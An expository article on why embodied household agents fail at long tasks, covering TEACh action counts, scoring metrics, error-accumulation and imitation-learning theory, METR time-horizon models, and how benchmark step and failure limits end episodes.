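# Long-horizon planning failures in embodied agents: how action count and error recovery shape task success

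## What a household task of a hundred actions involves

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a body, which may be a physical robot or a simulated figure in a virtual house. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) explains that an embodied agent's actions affect its own future situation, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. Household chores are a common test for embodied agents, and many recent agents use a large language model to work out the steps of a chore from a typed request.

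In this field, an action is one primitive command to the agent's body, such as a step forward, a quarter turn, a pickup or a slice. The number of actions a task takes is its horizon. Simple chores take a few dozen actions and elaborate ones take several hundred. Agents that manage the simple chores often fail at the elaborate ones, which may be partly because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. Test rules that end an attempt after too many steps or errors may also contribute, as may the agents' poor recovery from errors.

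In most agents built on language models, the language model acts as the planner and turns the request into a list of subgoals, such as "pick up the mug". A second program, the executor, turns each subgoal into actions. *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes HELPER, a system whose plans are short Python programs with calls like "goto" and "pickup". Its executor builds a map from camera images, steers around furniture, and checks each action's preconditions, meaning whatever must be true before the action can work.

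*Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner limited to fourteen subgoal types and a fixed list of object names. If the language model writes "Cupboard" but the simulator only accepts "Cabinet", the system prompts it to choose the nearest name on the list. An executor then computes the shortest path to the target and moves the agent along it. Because the language model never chooses individual movements, a good plan can still fail if the executor leaves the agent at a bad angle to the sink.

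### From a request for coffee to 39 actions

Much of the evidence on long chores comes from TEACh ("Task-driven Embodied Agents that Chat"). *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) paired crowdworkers in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. One worker, the Commander, could see the task, the remaining steps and the location of any object, but could not touch anything. The other, the Follower, could move and handle objects but did not know the task and saw only a first-person view and a map of the room. They communicated by typed chat, without having to take turns.

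*Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical exchange, which is all the language a planner gets. The Commander asks for coffee in a clean mug and mentions that the mugs are in the microwave. The Follower asks how many, and the Commander says one.

The table below shows a plan for this request, using the subgoal types of Farag and colleagues. The distances are invented: 2 metres to the microwave, 1.5 metres from there to the sink, and 2 metres from the sink to the coffee machine. The step sizes are the simulator's defaults, 0.25 metres forward and 90 degrees per turn.

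| Subgoal | Actions | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Find the microwave | 8 forward, 2 turns | 10 |
| Open the microwave | Open | 1 |
| Find the mug | Look down | 1 |
| Pick up the mug | Pickup | 1 |
| Close the microwave | Close | 1 |
| Go to the sink | 6 forward, 2 turns | 8 |
| Clean the mug | Place in sink, tap on, tap off, Pickup | 4 |
| Go to the coffee machine | 8 forward, 2 turns | 10 |
| Place the mug in the machine | Place | 1 |
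| Switch the machine on | ToggleOn | 1 |
| Switch the machine off | ToggleOff | 1 |
| **Total: 11 subgoals** | | **39** |

Cleaning takes four actions because TEACh has no "clean" command. Its Followers have sixteen actions, eight for moving and looking and eight for handling objects, and everything else is a combination of these. Of the 39 actions here, 29 are walking, turning or looking. Real sessions have about the same mix. When Padmakumar and colleagues cut their sessions into shorter segments at points in the dialogue, each segment had an average of 19.76 human actions still to be done, of which 4.74 involved handling an object.

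The job takes 39 actions when the route is known and nothing goes wrong. Human Followers averaged 55 for Make Coffee. In one of the published sessions, the Commander names the wrong place for the mug, and the Follower has to search and then ask for help. In another, the Follower has to clear out the sink before putting the mug in it.

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research benchmark built on the same simulator, includes a task in which the agent must drink a mug of coffee, then wash the mug and store it. In one version, the mug starts out dirty and the sink is full. The agent first plans to take the mug straight to the coffee machine. When it sees that the mug is dirty, it must add a trip to the sink. When it sees that the sink is full, it must also put the mug on the counter, lift out a wine bottle, set that down, and go back for a potato before it can start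 washing. These changes add at least half a dozen subgoals to the plan, although the instruction is the same.

### How long the twelve chores are

TEACh has twelve task types, several of which are templates. For example, "Put All X On Y" covers both putting forks on countertops and putting tissue boxes on side tables. Counting all such variants, the dataset has 438 distinct tasks in 109 rooms. Each type is defined by the final state of the room, so any sequence of actions that produces that state counts as success. Some task types include others, as Prepare Breakfast includes Make Coffee and Make Plate of Toast.

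The counts below, from Padmakumar and colleagues, are rounded to whole numbers. They cover human Followers' actions in successful sessions, excluding chat messages and anything the Commander did.

| Task type | Example | Mean human Follower actions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water Plant | Water the house plant | 52 | 31 |
| Make Coffee | Fill a clean mug with coffee | 55 | 34 |
| Clean All X | Wash every plate | 74 | 60 |
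| Put All X On Y | Put all forks on any countertop | 82 | 66 |
| Boil Potato | Cook a potato in water | 105 | 80 |
| Make Plate of Toast | Serve toast on a clean plate | 108 | 56 |
| N Slices of X in Y | One slice of lettuce in a bowl | 114 | 94 |
| Put All X in One Y | All remote controls on one chair | 116 | 90 |
| N Cooked X Slices in Y | One cooked potato slice in a bowl | 155 | 75 |
| Prepare Sandwich | Make a sandwich | 196 | 84 |
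| Prepare Salad | Make a salad | 206 | 111 |
| Prepare Breakfast | Coffee, toast and other dishes | 295 | 139 |
| **All sessions** | | **132** | **110** |

Eight of the twelve task types average more than a hundred actions. The count also varies widely within a type, so making a salad can sometimes take fewer actions than boiling a potato.

These means are higher than the minimum number of actions a task requires. Min and colleagues examined the human demonstrations in the training data, which were split into dialogue segments. They found that 22% of the segments contained movements that cancelled out, such as a right turn followed by a left turn. In 27%, the Follower did something to an object and promptly undid it, most often by putting it down and picking it straight back up. Followers were probably looking around in some cases and bored in others. Deitke and colleagues likewise attribute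 TEACh's length partly to "non-optimal planning". They compare it with ALFRED, an older benchmark in the same simulator, where an automatic planner produced demonstrations of about 50 actions.

The mean action counts don't predict how many actions an agent will use, either. Padmakumar and colleagues also wrote a pair of rule-based programs to play both roles. On Make Coffee, the two programs together averaged 120 actions per session, compared with 72 for a pair of humans.

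### The Trajectory from Dialogue test

Of the several tests TEACh supports, Trajectory from Dialogue matters most for long horizons. The agent starts where the human Follower started, receives the whole conversation as one block of text, and must carry out the entire chore without asking any questions. The attempt ends when the agent issues a stop command, takes 1,000 steps, or fails 30 actions.

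Because the planner gets the whole conversation at once, it may have advice that the human Follower received only after getting stuck, like the hint about the full sink. But the conversation also includes small talk, remarks out of order, and instructions that the Commander later took back, so the planner has to work out which parts to follow.

Farag and colleagues report an average of 117 human actions per task for this test. The 132 in the table is a separate figure that covers all 3,320 successful sessions. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves put the test's average at about 130, so Farag and colleagues' lower figure probably reflects a different selection of sessions.

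TEACh is still in use. *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026), a paper on faster generation of plans written as code, includes a version of the coffee request in which the mug is already in the sink.

### Three ways to score an attempt

Success rate is the share of episodes in which every required condition holds at the end. Make Coffee requires the mug to be clean and filled with coffee. An agent that fills a dirty mug scores zero, as does one that never leaves its starting position.

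Goal-condition success gives partial credit by measuring the fraction of required conditions that hold at the end, so the dirty mug of coffee scores one half. TEACh calculates this fraction for each episode and averages over episodes. Suppose an agent meets one of two conditions in one task and nine of ten in another. Its score is the mean of 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.70. Pooling the conditions would give ten out of twelve, or 0.83. The per-episode average keeps long tasks with many conditions from dominating the result.

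The path-weighted score takes either of these and scales it down when the agent used more actions than the human did:

path-weighted score = m × R / max(R, A)

Here m is the episode's success (0 or 1) or its goal-condition fraction, R is the number of actions in the human reference demonstration, and A is the number the agent took. If the reference has 55 actions, an agent that succeeds in 110 scores 1 × 55/110 = 0.5. An agent that leaves the mug dirty after 110 actions, meeting half the goal conditions, scores 0.5 × 55/110 = 0.25 on the goal-condition version. An agent that succeeds in 39 actions scores 1, because the maximum in the denominator rules out a bonus for using fewer actions than the human. The reference is fairly lenient because human Followers take unnecessary actions. Actions taken to recover from an error count toward A, so they can lower the score even when the recovery works.

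Humans also fail some TEACh tasks. Of the 4,365 sessions that Padmakumar and colleagues collected, 3,320 succeeded. The paper reports a success rate of 74.17%, which does not match these counts. Success was lowest on Prepare Breakfast and Boil Potato. In Boil Potato, when the pot is too big for the sink, the Follower has to carry water to it in a cup. But common causes of failure also included lost connections, partners who stopped responding, and the simulator's strict limits on where objects can be put down. The human success rate therefore reflects the difficulty of working with a stranger through a web interface as much as the difficulty of the chores, and it is a poor ceiling for agents. The test uses only sessions in which the humans succeeded, so every task in it has at least one known solution.

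### What makes a long chore hard to plan

The agent sees only what its camera points at. Farag and colleagues have their agent tour the room before starting work, making a full rotation at the centre of the room and at the centre of each quarter of the floor. At 90 degrees a turn, that makes twenty turns before the first subgoal, and the agent still cannot see inside a closed fridge. Common sense about where things belong is of limited help because TEACh places objects at random, so a potato may be in the garbage bin. HELPER still prompts a language model for likely locations, but Farag and colleagues decided against this and have their agent search only the places that the dialogue mentions.

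The agent can also hold only one object at a time, so much of any plan goes to picking things up and putting them down. Farag and colleagues wrote an example plan for their planner to make one slice of toast, and nine of its twenty subgoals involve only picking something up or putting it down. The agent must set the bread on the counter to free its hand for the knife, then put down the knife to free its hand for the slice. A pot held out in front can also hit a refrigerator on a path that would be clear for an empty-handed agent, or block the camera's view of the sink.

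Forty actions after washing a mug, an agent still needs a record that the mug is clean and where it now stands, but a language model has only what its prompt contains. The executor of Farag and colleagues therefore logs each object it has observed, with its position, its condition (clean, sliced, open) and whatever contains it. When an action fails, the executor keeps the prompt short by passing the model only the entries for objects in the plan, so the model isn't told about an obstacle the plan never mentioned. In AsgardBench, by Tupini and colleagues, the model instead receives new images, its action history and its previous plan after every action. It must then write out all the remaining steps again, though only the next one takes effect.

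Finally, the steps depend on one another. Slicing requires a knife in the hand, and picking up the knife requires an empty hand. A running microwave must be turned off before it can be opened. One unmet precondition can lead to several others. In the case of the full sink, the agent needs space to wash the mug, a free hand to make space, and somewhere to put the mug down to free its hand. If the planner leaves out putting down the mug, the executor tries to lift a wine bottle with the hand that holds the mug, and the simulator rejects the action.

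## The theory of error accumulation

The simplest theory of long chores treats a task as a chain in which every action has to work. Suppose each action succeeds with probability p, whatever came before it, and one failure ruins the task. Two actions in a row succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and a whole task of n actions with probability

success = p^n

The table applies this to the average number of human actions in TEACh for Water Plant (52), the Trajectory from Dialogue test (117, from Farag and colleagues) and Prepare Breakfast (295).

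| Success per action | 52 actions | 117 actions | 295 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 59% | 31% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 77% | 56% | 23% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 89% | 74% |

An agent that gets 99 of every 100 actions right would succeed at watering the plant more than half the time but almost never at making breakfast, because its chance of success halves with every 69 actions a task requires. To make breakfast successfully nine times out of ten, it could make only about one error in 2,800 actions.

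### Adding recovery

Now let q be the chance that an action goes wrong (so q = 1 − p), and let r be the share of errors that the agent repairs. An action then ruins the task only if it goes wrong and the repair doesn't happen, which has probability q(1 − r):

success = (1 − q(1 − r))^n

With q at 1% and r at 80%, one action in 500 makes the task fail, compared with one in 100 without recovery. The success rate rises from 31% to 79% for a 117-action task and from 5% to 55% for a 295-action task. The next table shows other combinations of q and r at 117 actions.

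| Error rate q | r = 0 | r = 50% | r = 80% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 56% | 79% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 56% | 75% | 89% | 94% |

Halving the error rate q has the same effect as halving the share of errors that go unrepaired. This is equivalent to raising the share of errors repaired from 0% to 50% for an agent that repairs nothing, or from 80% to 90% for one that repairs 80%.

The same increase in r therefore raises success more for an agent that already recovers well. With q at 1%, raising r from zero to 10% lifts success at 117 actions by 4 percentage points, from 31% to 35%. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 10 points.

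### Where the assumptions break

Errors cluster in particular episodes because some rooms are cramped and others are easy, so they are not independent. Take an agent that gets 99.9% of actions right in half of its episodes and 98.1% in the other half. Its average is still 99%, but its success rate at 117 actions is 50%, rather than the 31% expected if errors were independent, because many of its errors fall in episodes that had already failed from an earlier error. Dependence can also lower the success rate if an early mistake makes later ones more likely, a possibility researchers have tested in controlled experiments.

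Variation in length, like clustering, raises the completion rate above what the formula predicts. If every breakfast took 295 actions, the formula gives an agent with 99% success per action a 5% completion rate. If half of all breakfasts took 156 actions and half took 434, which matches the mean and standard deviation of TEACh's human sessions, the same agent would complete 11% of them.

Actions also differ in risk. In the coffee plan of the previous section, 29 of the 39 actions are walking, turning or looking, which probably fail less often than handling an object. If these movements fail 0.1% of the time and the other ten actions fail 3.6% of the time, the average error rate is still about 1%, and the plan succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 68% if all actions are equally risky. However, plan length becomes a worse guide to difficulty. Washing one more plate adds only a few actions,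 but it adds much more risk than the many extra movements needed in a larger kitchen.

The recovery formula also assumes that every error is equally likely to be repaired. An agent can put down the wrong mug, but it can't undo slicing a potato. If a tenth of errors are irreversible, r cannot exceed 90%. With q at 1%, no recovery method can then raise success at 117 actions above 89%.

Other errors are harmless. The human demonstrations in TEACh contain many actions that the Follower immediately undid, and the chores still got done. Counting every pointless or rejected action as an error would therefore overstate q. It would also miss some serious errors, since the simulator does not reject an action like filling a dirty mug with coffee.

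Finally, repairs take actions, and those can fail too. Suppose each repair takes ten actions, all as risky as any other. The chance s of getting past one planned action then satisfies

s = 1 − q + q × r × s^10

because either the action works, or it fails in a repairable way and the agent gets through all ten repair actions. With q at 1% and r at 80%, this correction lowers success at 117 actions only from 79% to 78%. With q at 5%, it lowers success from 31% to 15%. An agent that errs often spends much of its time on repairs that themselves need repairing, and a benchmark's limits on steps and failed actions may end the episode before it finishes.

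### The quadratic bound in imitation learning

The calculations so far assume that a mistake does not make the agent worse at choosing its next action, but it might if the agent learned from demonstrations. Imitation learning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the agent observes, to copy an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the policy to records of what the expert saw and did. An expert seldom knocks over a mug, so the records contain few examples of what to do with a mug lying on its side.

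Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in a situation that the expert would have met. By step t, the policy has made at least one error with probability at most tε. In the worst case it is lost from then on and gets every later step wrong. Adding up these probabilities over a task of T steps gives ε + 2ε + … + Tε, which is about half of T²ε. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

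J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the total cost of an episode and each step costs between 0 and 1.

At 117 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 13.7 extra mistakes, whereas independent errors would produce 0.12 on average. In some problems, mistakes do grow quadratically with the number of steps. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example whose formula matches a predictor that stays wrong after an error until a second error happens to correct it. At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 36 mistakes in 117 steps, compared with 1.2 for independent errors.

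The bound is quadratic because it sums a penalty over every step, though, while a success rate counts each chore only once. The policy departs from the expert somewhere in the episode with probability at most Tε, so its success rate is at most Tε below the expert's. That limit is close to the drop p^n gives when errors are rare. The quadratic bound therefore doesn't mean that success on household chores falls faster than p^n. It matters more for scores that accumulate during an episode, such as the number of failed actions.

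### DAgger and the linear bound

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to cover situations that an expert's demonstrations leave out. It first trains a policy on the demonstrations and lets the policy act. The expert then gives the correct action for each situation the policy reached. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. Finally, it keeps the policy that did best on a validation test.

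The corresponding bound is

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε' + a constant

Here ε' is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations that the successive policies reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with an episode run entirely by the expert, then replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times the chance of an error to the expected total cost, and there are T replacements.

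The bound is linear in T only if u stays small, which depends on the task. An expert can fix a mug left on the wrong counter in a few actions. But if the agent spoils the only potato, it can't complete any step that needs the potato, so u can approach T and the bound becomes quadratic again. DAgger can therefore teach an agent to recover only where recovery is possible. The two error rates also differ, because ε covers the states an expert reaches, while ε' includes those a partly trained policy reaches, where the right action may be harder to learn. DAgger also needs an expert to be available for a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT.

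### Is the penalty for length inevitable?

These results encouraged the view that behaviour cloning suffers on long tasks unless an expert can step in during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that the penalty partly reflects the choice of training loss and the way earlier authors analysed it. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Developers already train language models this way. For a deterministic expert, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

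J*(expert) − J*(policy) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / D

where J* is expected total reward, R is the largest total reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and D is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. The standard analysis had given a bound larger by a factor of the task's length.

The key step in the proof is to show that the chance of the policy and expert disagreeing anywhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. This holds because they take the same actions, and so meet the same situations, until they first disagree. The proof can therefore move from the expert's situations to the policy's without the extra factor that this move produced in the older analysis.

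This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who fixed the error rate per step and let the task grow, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. Under their conditions, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability of any disagreement in an episode stays the same as tasks get longer, so the error rate per step has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to task length. In the simplest model, p rises with n, and p^n stays level.

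The result requires that one of the candidate policies behave exactly like the expert. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, so that a longer task doesn't require a larger policy. If no candidate matches the expert, task length can again multiply the mismatch, depending on how one measures the mismatch. If the expert acts partly at random and there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task length.

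Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the original conditions, no method outperforms theirs in every case, even if it can query an expert. DAgger still does better in special cases, such as when the expert's first action is very hard to copy but the resulting mistake is easy to correct one step later.

In their experiments, the gap to the expert did not grow when a simulated figure had to walk for longer or a program had to play more of the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow when a model had to close longer strings of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings need a more complex expert. Household chores seem closer to the bracket task, since making breakfast means keeping track of more objects than making coffee. TEACh's human Followers are also far from deterministic. The horizon-free guarantee probably doesn't fully apply to such chores.

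### Continuous movements

A learned policy can exactly match an expert's choice between discrete actions such as "open" and "pickup", but it will almost never exactly match continuous commands, such as the velocity of a robot arm. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, in the continuous case, error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance fade on their own.

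The proof uses two possible worlds that the demonstrations do not distinguish. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep that world steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would copy the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise one of the two. Under exponential growth of 5% per step, an error of 1 millimetre reaches 30 centimetres after 117 steps.

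This worst-case result covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most random noise that does not depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's trajectories can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

Action chunking, a common practice in robotics, gets around the result for stable systems. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before taking a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that with long enough chunks in a stable system, execution error stays within a constant multiple of training error, however long the task. For unstable systems with a stabilising expert, they propose slightly disturbing the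 expert's movements during some demonstrations while recording the commands the expert intended. This adds small recoveries to the data without DAgger's repeated rounds.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that executing actions in chunks reduces error because the policy acts on older observations, which date from a time when less error had built up. In their worst case, error over H steps grows like 2^H for a policy that decides afresh at every step, and like (k + 1)^(H/k) for one that chooses k actions at a time. A policy that decides at every step from an observation k steps old has the same bound as chunking, although it makes as many decisions as the first policy. The benefit therefore doesn't come from having fewer decisions to get wrong, which was the usual explanation.

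Both bounds are extremely large for realistic lengths, so the success rates are better evidence. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies succeeded 69% of the time when deciding afresh, 89% with chunks and 94% with delayed observations. On Tool Hang, a precise insertion task, chunks raised success from 28% to 75% and delayed observations raised it to 52%, so delay accounted for about half of the gain from chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the rest to an effect like averaging several models, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations of different ages.

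Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability that such guarantees require by slightly altering one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracking whether the deviation grew or shrank. Most points gave no clear answer. Among those that did, growth was more common than shrinkage, and letting the policy replan after every step rarely reversed the growth. Frequent replanning therefore doesn't guarantee a high r in the recovery formula. Goyal suggests training policies explicitly on disturbed states instead, which is close to the idea behind DAgger and has some theoretical support in continuous systems. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, for one plasma-control problem, training on the learner's own trajectories reduces error growth from exponential to polynomial.

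### The half-life model

For many tasks nobody has a meaningful count of actions, so some researchers measure length by the time a human needs. The research organisation METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which summarises each AI agent by its 50% time horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds on half of the tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the success rates in METR's data follow

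success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the time a human needs and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. This is p^n with minutes in place of actions. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute after getting this far, stays constant. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The horizon for 80% success should be 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. For the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

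Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that AI agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The second inference is weak because the recovery formula above also gives exponential decline, with a hazard of q(1 − r). An agent that makes one error in 100 steps and repairs none has the same curve as one that makes five in 100 and repairs 80% of them.

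The constant hazard itself also came into doubt. Ord had already noticed that human success fell more slowly than the model predicts. Humans succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Across METR's models, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, not three times. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis after a reanalysis with a more flexible curve:

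success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale. At k = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k below 1, an agent does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

A curve of this kind can fall even if agents do not get safer as they work. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 2% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 0.1%. The average risk is 1.05% at the start but 0.34% among attempts that survive 100 steps, because most attempts at the riskier tasks have already failed. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are often compatible with a falling, constant or even rising risk within each task.

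Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a task of length t equals the chance of succeeding once at a task of length 2t. The equivalent length is more than 2t if the hazard falls and less than 2t if it rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, but in the later release that result disappeared when the analysis kept only tasks with directly measured human times.

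Even the stronger result assumes that a 30-minute task is equivalent to the first half of a 60-minute task. Without that assumption, the result could simply mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time humans need to complete them. Zhao recommends running the same task many times at several lengths, with deliberately inserted errors. TEACh roughly provides one task at two lengths, because Prepare Breakfast contains Make Coffee, but the other dishes add new objects and new kinds of subgoal as well as more actions.

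## How step limits and failed-action limits end an episode

The recovery formula allows unlimited repairs, but benchmarks do not. TEACh ends an attempt after 1,000 steps or 30 failed actions, even if the agent is one pickup short of finishing. Other benchmarks have very different limits, partly because they count different things as a step.

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongAct, a set of 300 chores in simulated multi-room houses. Each chore combines about nine goals, such as putting a laptop on the desk, bringing coffee and switching on the lamp. An episode can run for up to 16,000 steps, but a forward step covers 5 centimetres, compared with 25 in TEACh, so crossing a five-metre room takes 100 steps instead of 20.

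*EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models in four simulated environments. In the two household environments, a step is a whole skill, such as "find an apple", which may involve dozens of movements. *EMMOE* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) counts steps in a similar way for a simulated robot with 100 everyday tasks. The robot can try a skill up to three times within one step, so a single failed step may represent three failed attempts.

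| Benchmark | What counts as a step | Step limit | Limit on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEACh | One action, 0.25 m per move | 1,000 | 30 failed actions |
| LongAct | One action, 0.05 m per move | 16,000 | None stated |
| EmbodiedBench, household | One skill | 30 | More than 10 invalid actions |
| EmbodiedBench, navigation | One move, turn or camera tilt | 20 | More than 10 invalid actions |
| EmbodiedBench, manipulation | One arm movement | 15 | More than 10 invalid actions |
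| EMMOE | One subtask, with up to three tries | 20 | None, but failures use up steps |

EmbodiedBench also ends an episode if the model returns an empty plan, which happens when the model wrongly assumes that the task is complete.

Limits can differ even between studies that use the same tasks. *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of the software built around the models in embodied agents, allows 200 steps on seven ALFRED tasks, while EmbodiedBench allows 30 skills on its own version of ALFRED. This makes their success rates hard to compare.

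Some of these limits leave little room for mistakes. The human demonstrations in EMMOE average just under ten subtasks, so an agent gets about twice as many steps as a person used. EmbodiedBench's long ALFRED tasks need more than 15 skills even with an ideal plan, which leaves fewer than 15 for searching and errors.

TEACh's step limit is 8.5 times the average of 117 human actions, but it is the same for every chore. It therefore allows 19 times the human average on Water Plant and only 3.4 times on Prepare Breakfast. The failed-action limit likewise allows one failure for every 1.7 human actions on Water Plant, but one for every ten on Prepare Breakfast. These limits could account for some of the drop in success on long chores.

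### When 30 failures are too few

Suppose every attempted action has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. At a 10% failure rate, 117 attempts produce about 12 failures on average, and the chance of reaching the 30-failure limit is about one in a million. With 300 attempts, the average is 30 failures, so about half of episodes reach the limit. The table gives the chance of at least 30 failures when the number of attempts equals the human average for each of three cases: the whole test, Prepare Salad and Prepare Breakfast.

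| Failure rate | 117 attempts | 206 attempts | 295 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 2% | 49% |
| 15% | 0.2% | 60% | 99% |
| 20% | 8% | 98% | over 99.9% |

In TEACh, an episode ends after 1,000 steps or 30 failed actions, so the failed-action limit tends to end it first if more than 3% of actions fail. This limit goes from rarely mattering to ending most episodes over a fairly narrow range of task lengths. An agent with a 15% failure rate would hardly ever reach it on an average task, but would reach it on most salad-making tasks.

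About a quarter of all actions handle an object. If only these can fail, making breakfast has about 71 risky actions, and 42% of them would have to fail to reach the failed-action limit. Isolated errors would seldom add up to that many, but repeated failed attempts at the same action could.

When an interaction fails, Farag and colleagues' executor turns the agent left or right, tilts the camera up or down, or steps closer or back, trying the interaction again after each of these six adjustments. An object that the agent cannot reach can therefore cause seven failures, one from the original attempt and six from the retries. Four such objects bring the count to 28, and a fifth ends the episode. The count may rise faster if a counter blocks a step towards an object, because that step can also fail. The recovery method may also add a missing step to the plan and then attempt the original subgoal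 again. If that sets off another seven attempts, the third unreachable object ends the episode.

Retries use up few failed actions when each attempt has a reasonable chance of working. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, an agent allowed up to seven attempts will succeed 92% of the time and fail about twice on average. Retries are wasted when the agent is attempting something impossible or pointless, such as washing a mug that is already clean.

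### How often the limit ended an episode

Farag and colleagues compared two versions of their agent on 181 episodes. When the agent tried to repair every failed subgoal, 8% of episodes ended because it exceeded the failed-action limit. The share fell to 6% when the agent could skip subgoals it judged unneeded. If these percentages refer to the same 181 episodes, the number fell from about 14 to about 11. Success rose from 33.7% to 36.5%, or by five episodes. Differences this small could be chance.

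About 64% of games still failed, so the failed-action limit accounts for roughly one failure in ten. This may overstate its effect, since an agent with 30 failed actions might not have finished the chore anyway.

In a log published by Li and colleagues, the step limit ends a hopeless attempt. The robot has to check a kitchen drawer and, if it is empty, put a can in it. It opens the drawer, tries to put the can in and fails. It then goes to the counter, fails to put the can there and returns to the drawer. It continues like this until it has used all 20 steps, nine of them on failed attempts to put down the can. The log has no step in which the robot picks up the can, so a higher limit would probably have led only to more failed attempts.

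Agents can also waste steps on actions that succeed. Li and colleagues found that weaker models often lost track of what they had already done and used up their remaining steps on subtasks that did nothing for the task.

In LongAct, the step limit probably has little to do with the low success rates. The best agent, the HoloMind system running on GPT-5, completed 16% of chores. It averaged 1,982 navigation steps, counting 25 centimetres of movement as one step. Even if all of those were forward movement, they would use about 9,900 of the 16,000 steps allowed. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, running without HoloMind, averaged 2,981 navigation steps, or up to 14,900 by the same calculation. Some of its episodes may well have reached the limit, but it met only 6% of the goal conditions, so it was not close to finishing.

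Limits could matter more for agents that keep looking for another way to do the job, because they are more likely to reach 30 failed actions than agents that work through their plan once and stop. Some of their attempts might have succeeded if the episode had continued.

### How path weighting treats recovery

The path-weighted score works like a gradual step limit because it falls when an agent takes more actions than the human did. Farag and colleagues' agent has a success rate of 36.5% but a path-weighted score of 20.6%. On ALFRED's public leaderboard, humans have a success rate of 91.0% in unfamiliar rooms and a path-weighted score of 85.8%.

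The agent would lose most of the same score to weighting even without recovery. The system without recovery scored 24.9% before weighting and 15.6% after, keeping 63% of its score, compared with 57% for the system with recovery. Much of the loss in both cases probably comes from the agent's tour of the room before it starts work. In a room four metres square, the tour takes at least 52 actions. The tour and the 39-action coffee plan together take 91 actions, which would score 0.60 against the human average of 55 actions even if nothing went wrong.

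However, recovery looks much less valuable after weighting. It raised the success rate by 11.6 percentage points but the weighted score by only 5.0. If the episodes that already succeeded kept their scores, those that recovery rescued received an average weight of about 0.43, which corresponds to 2.3 times as many actions as the human took.

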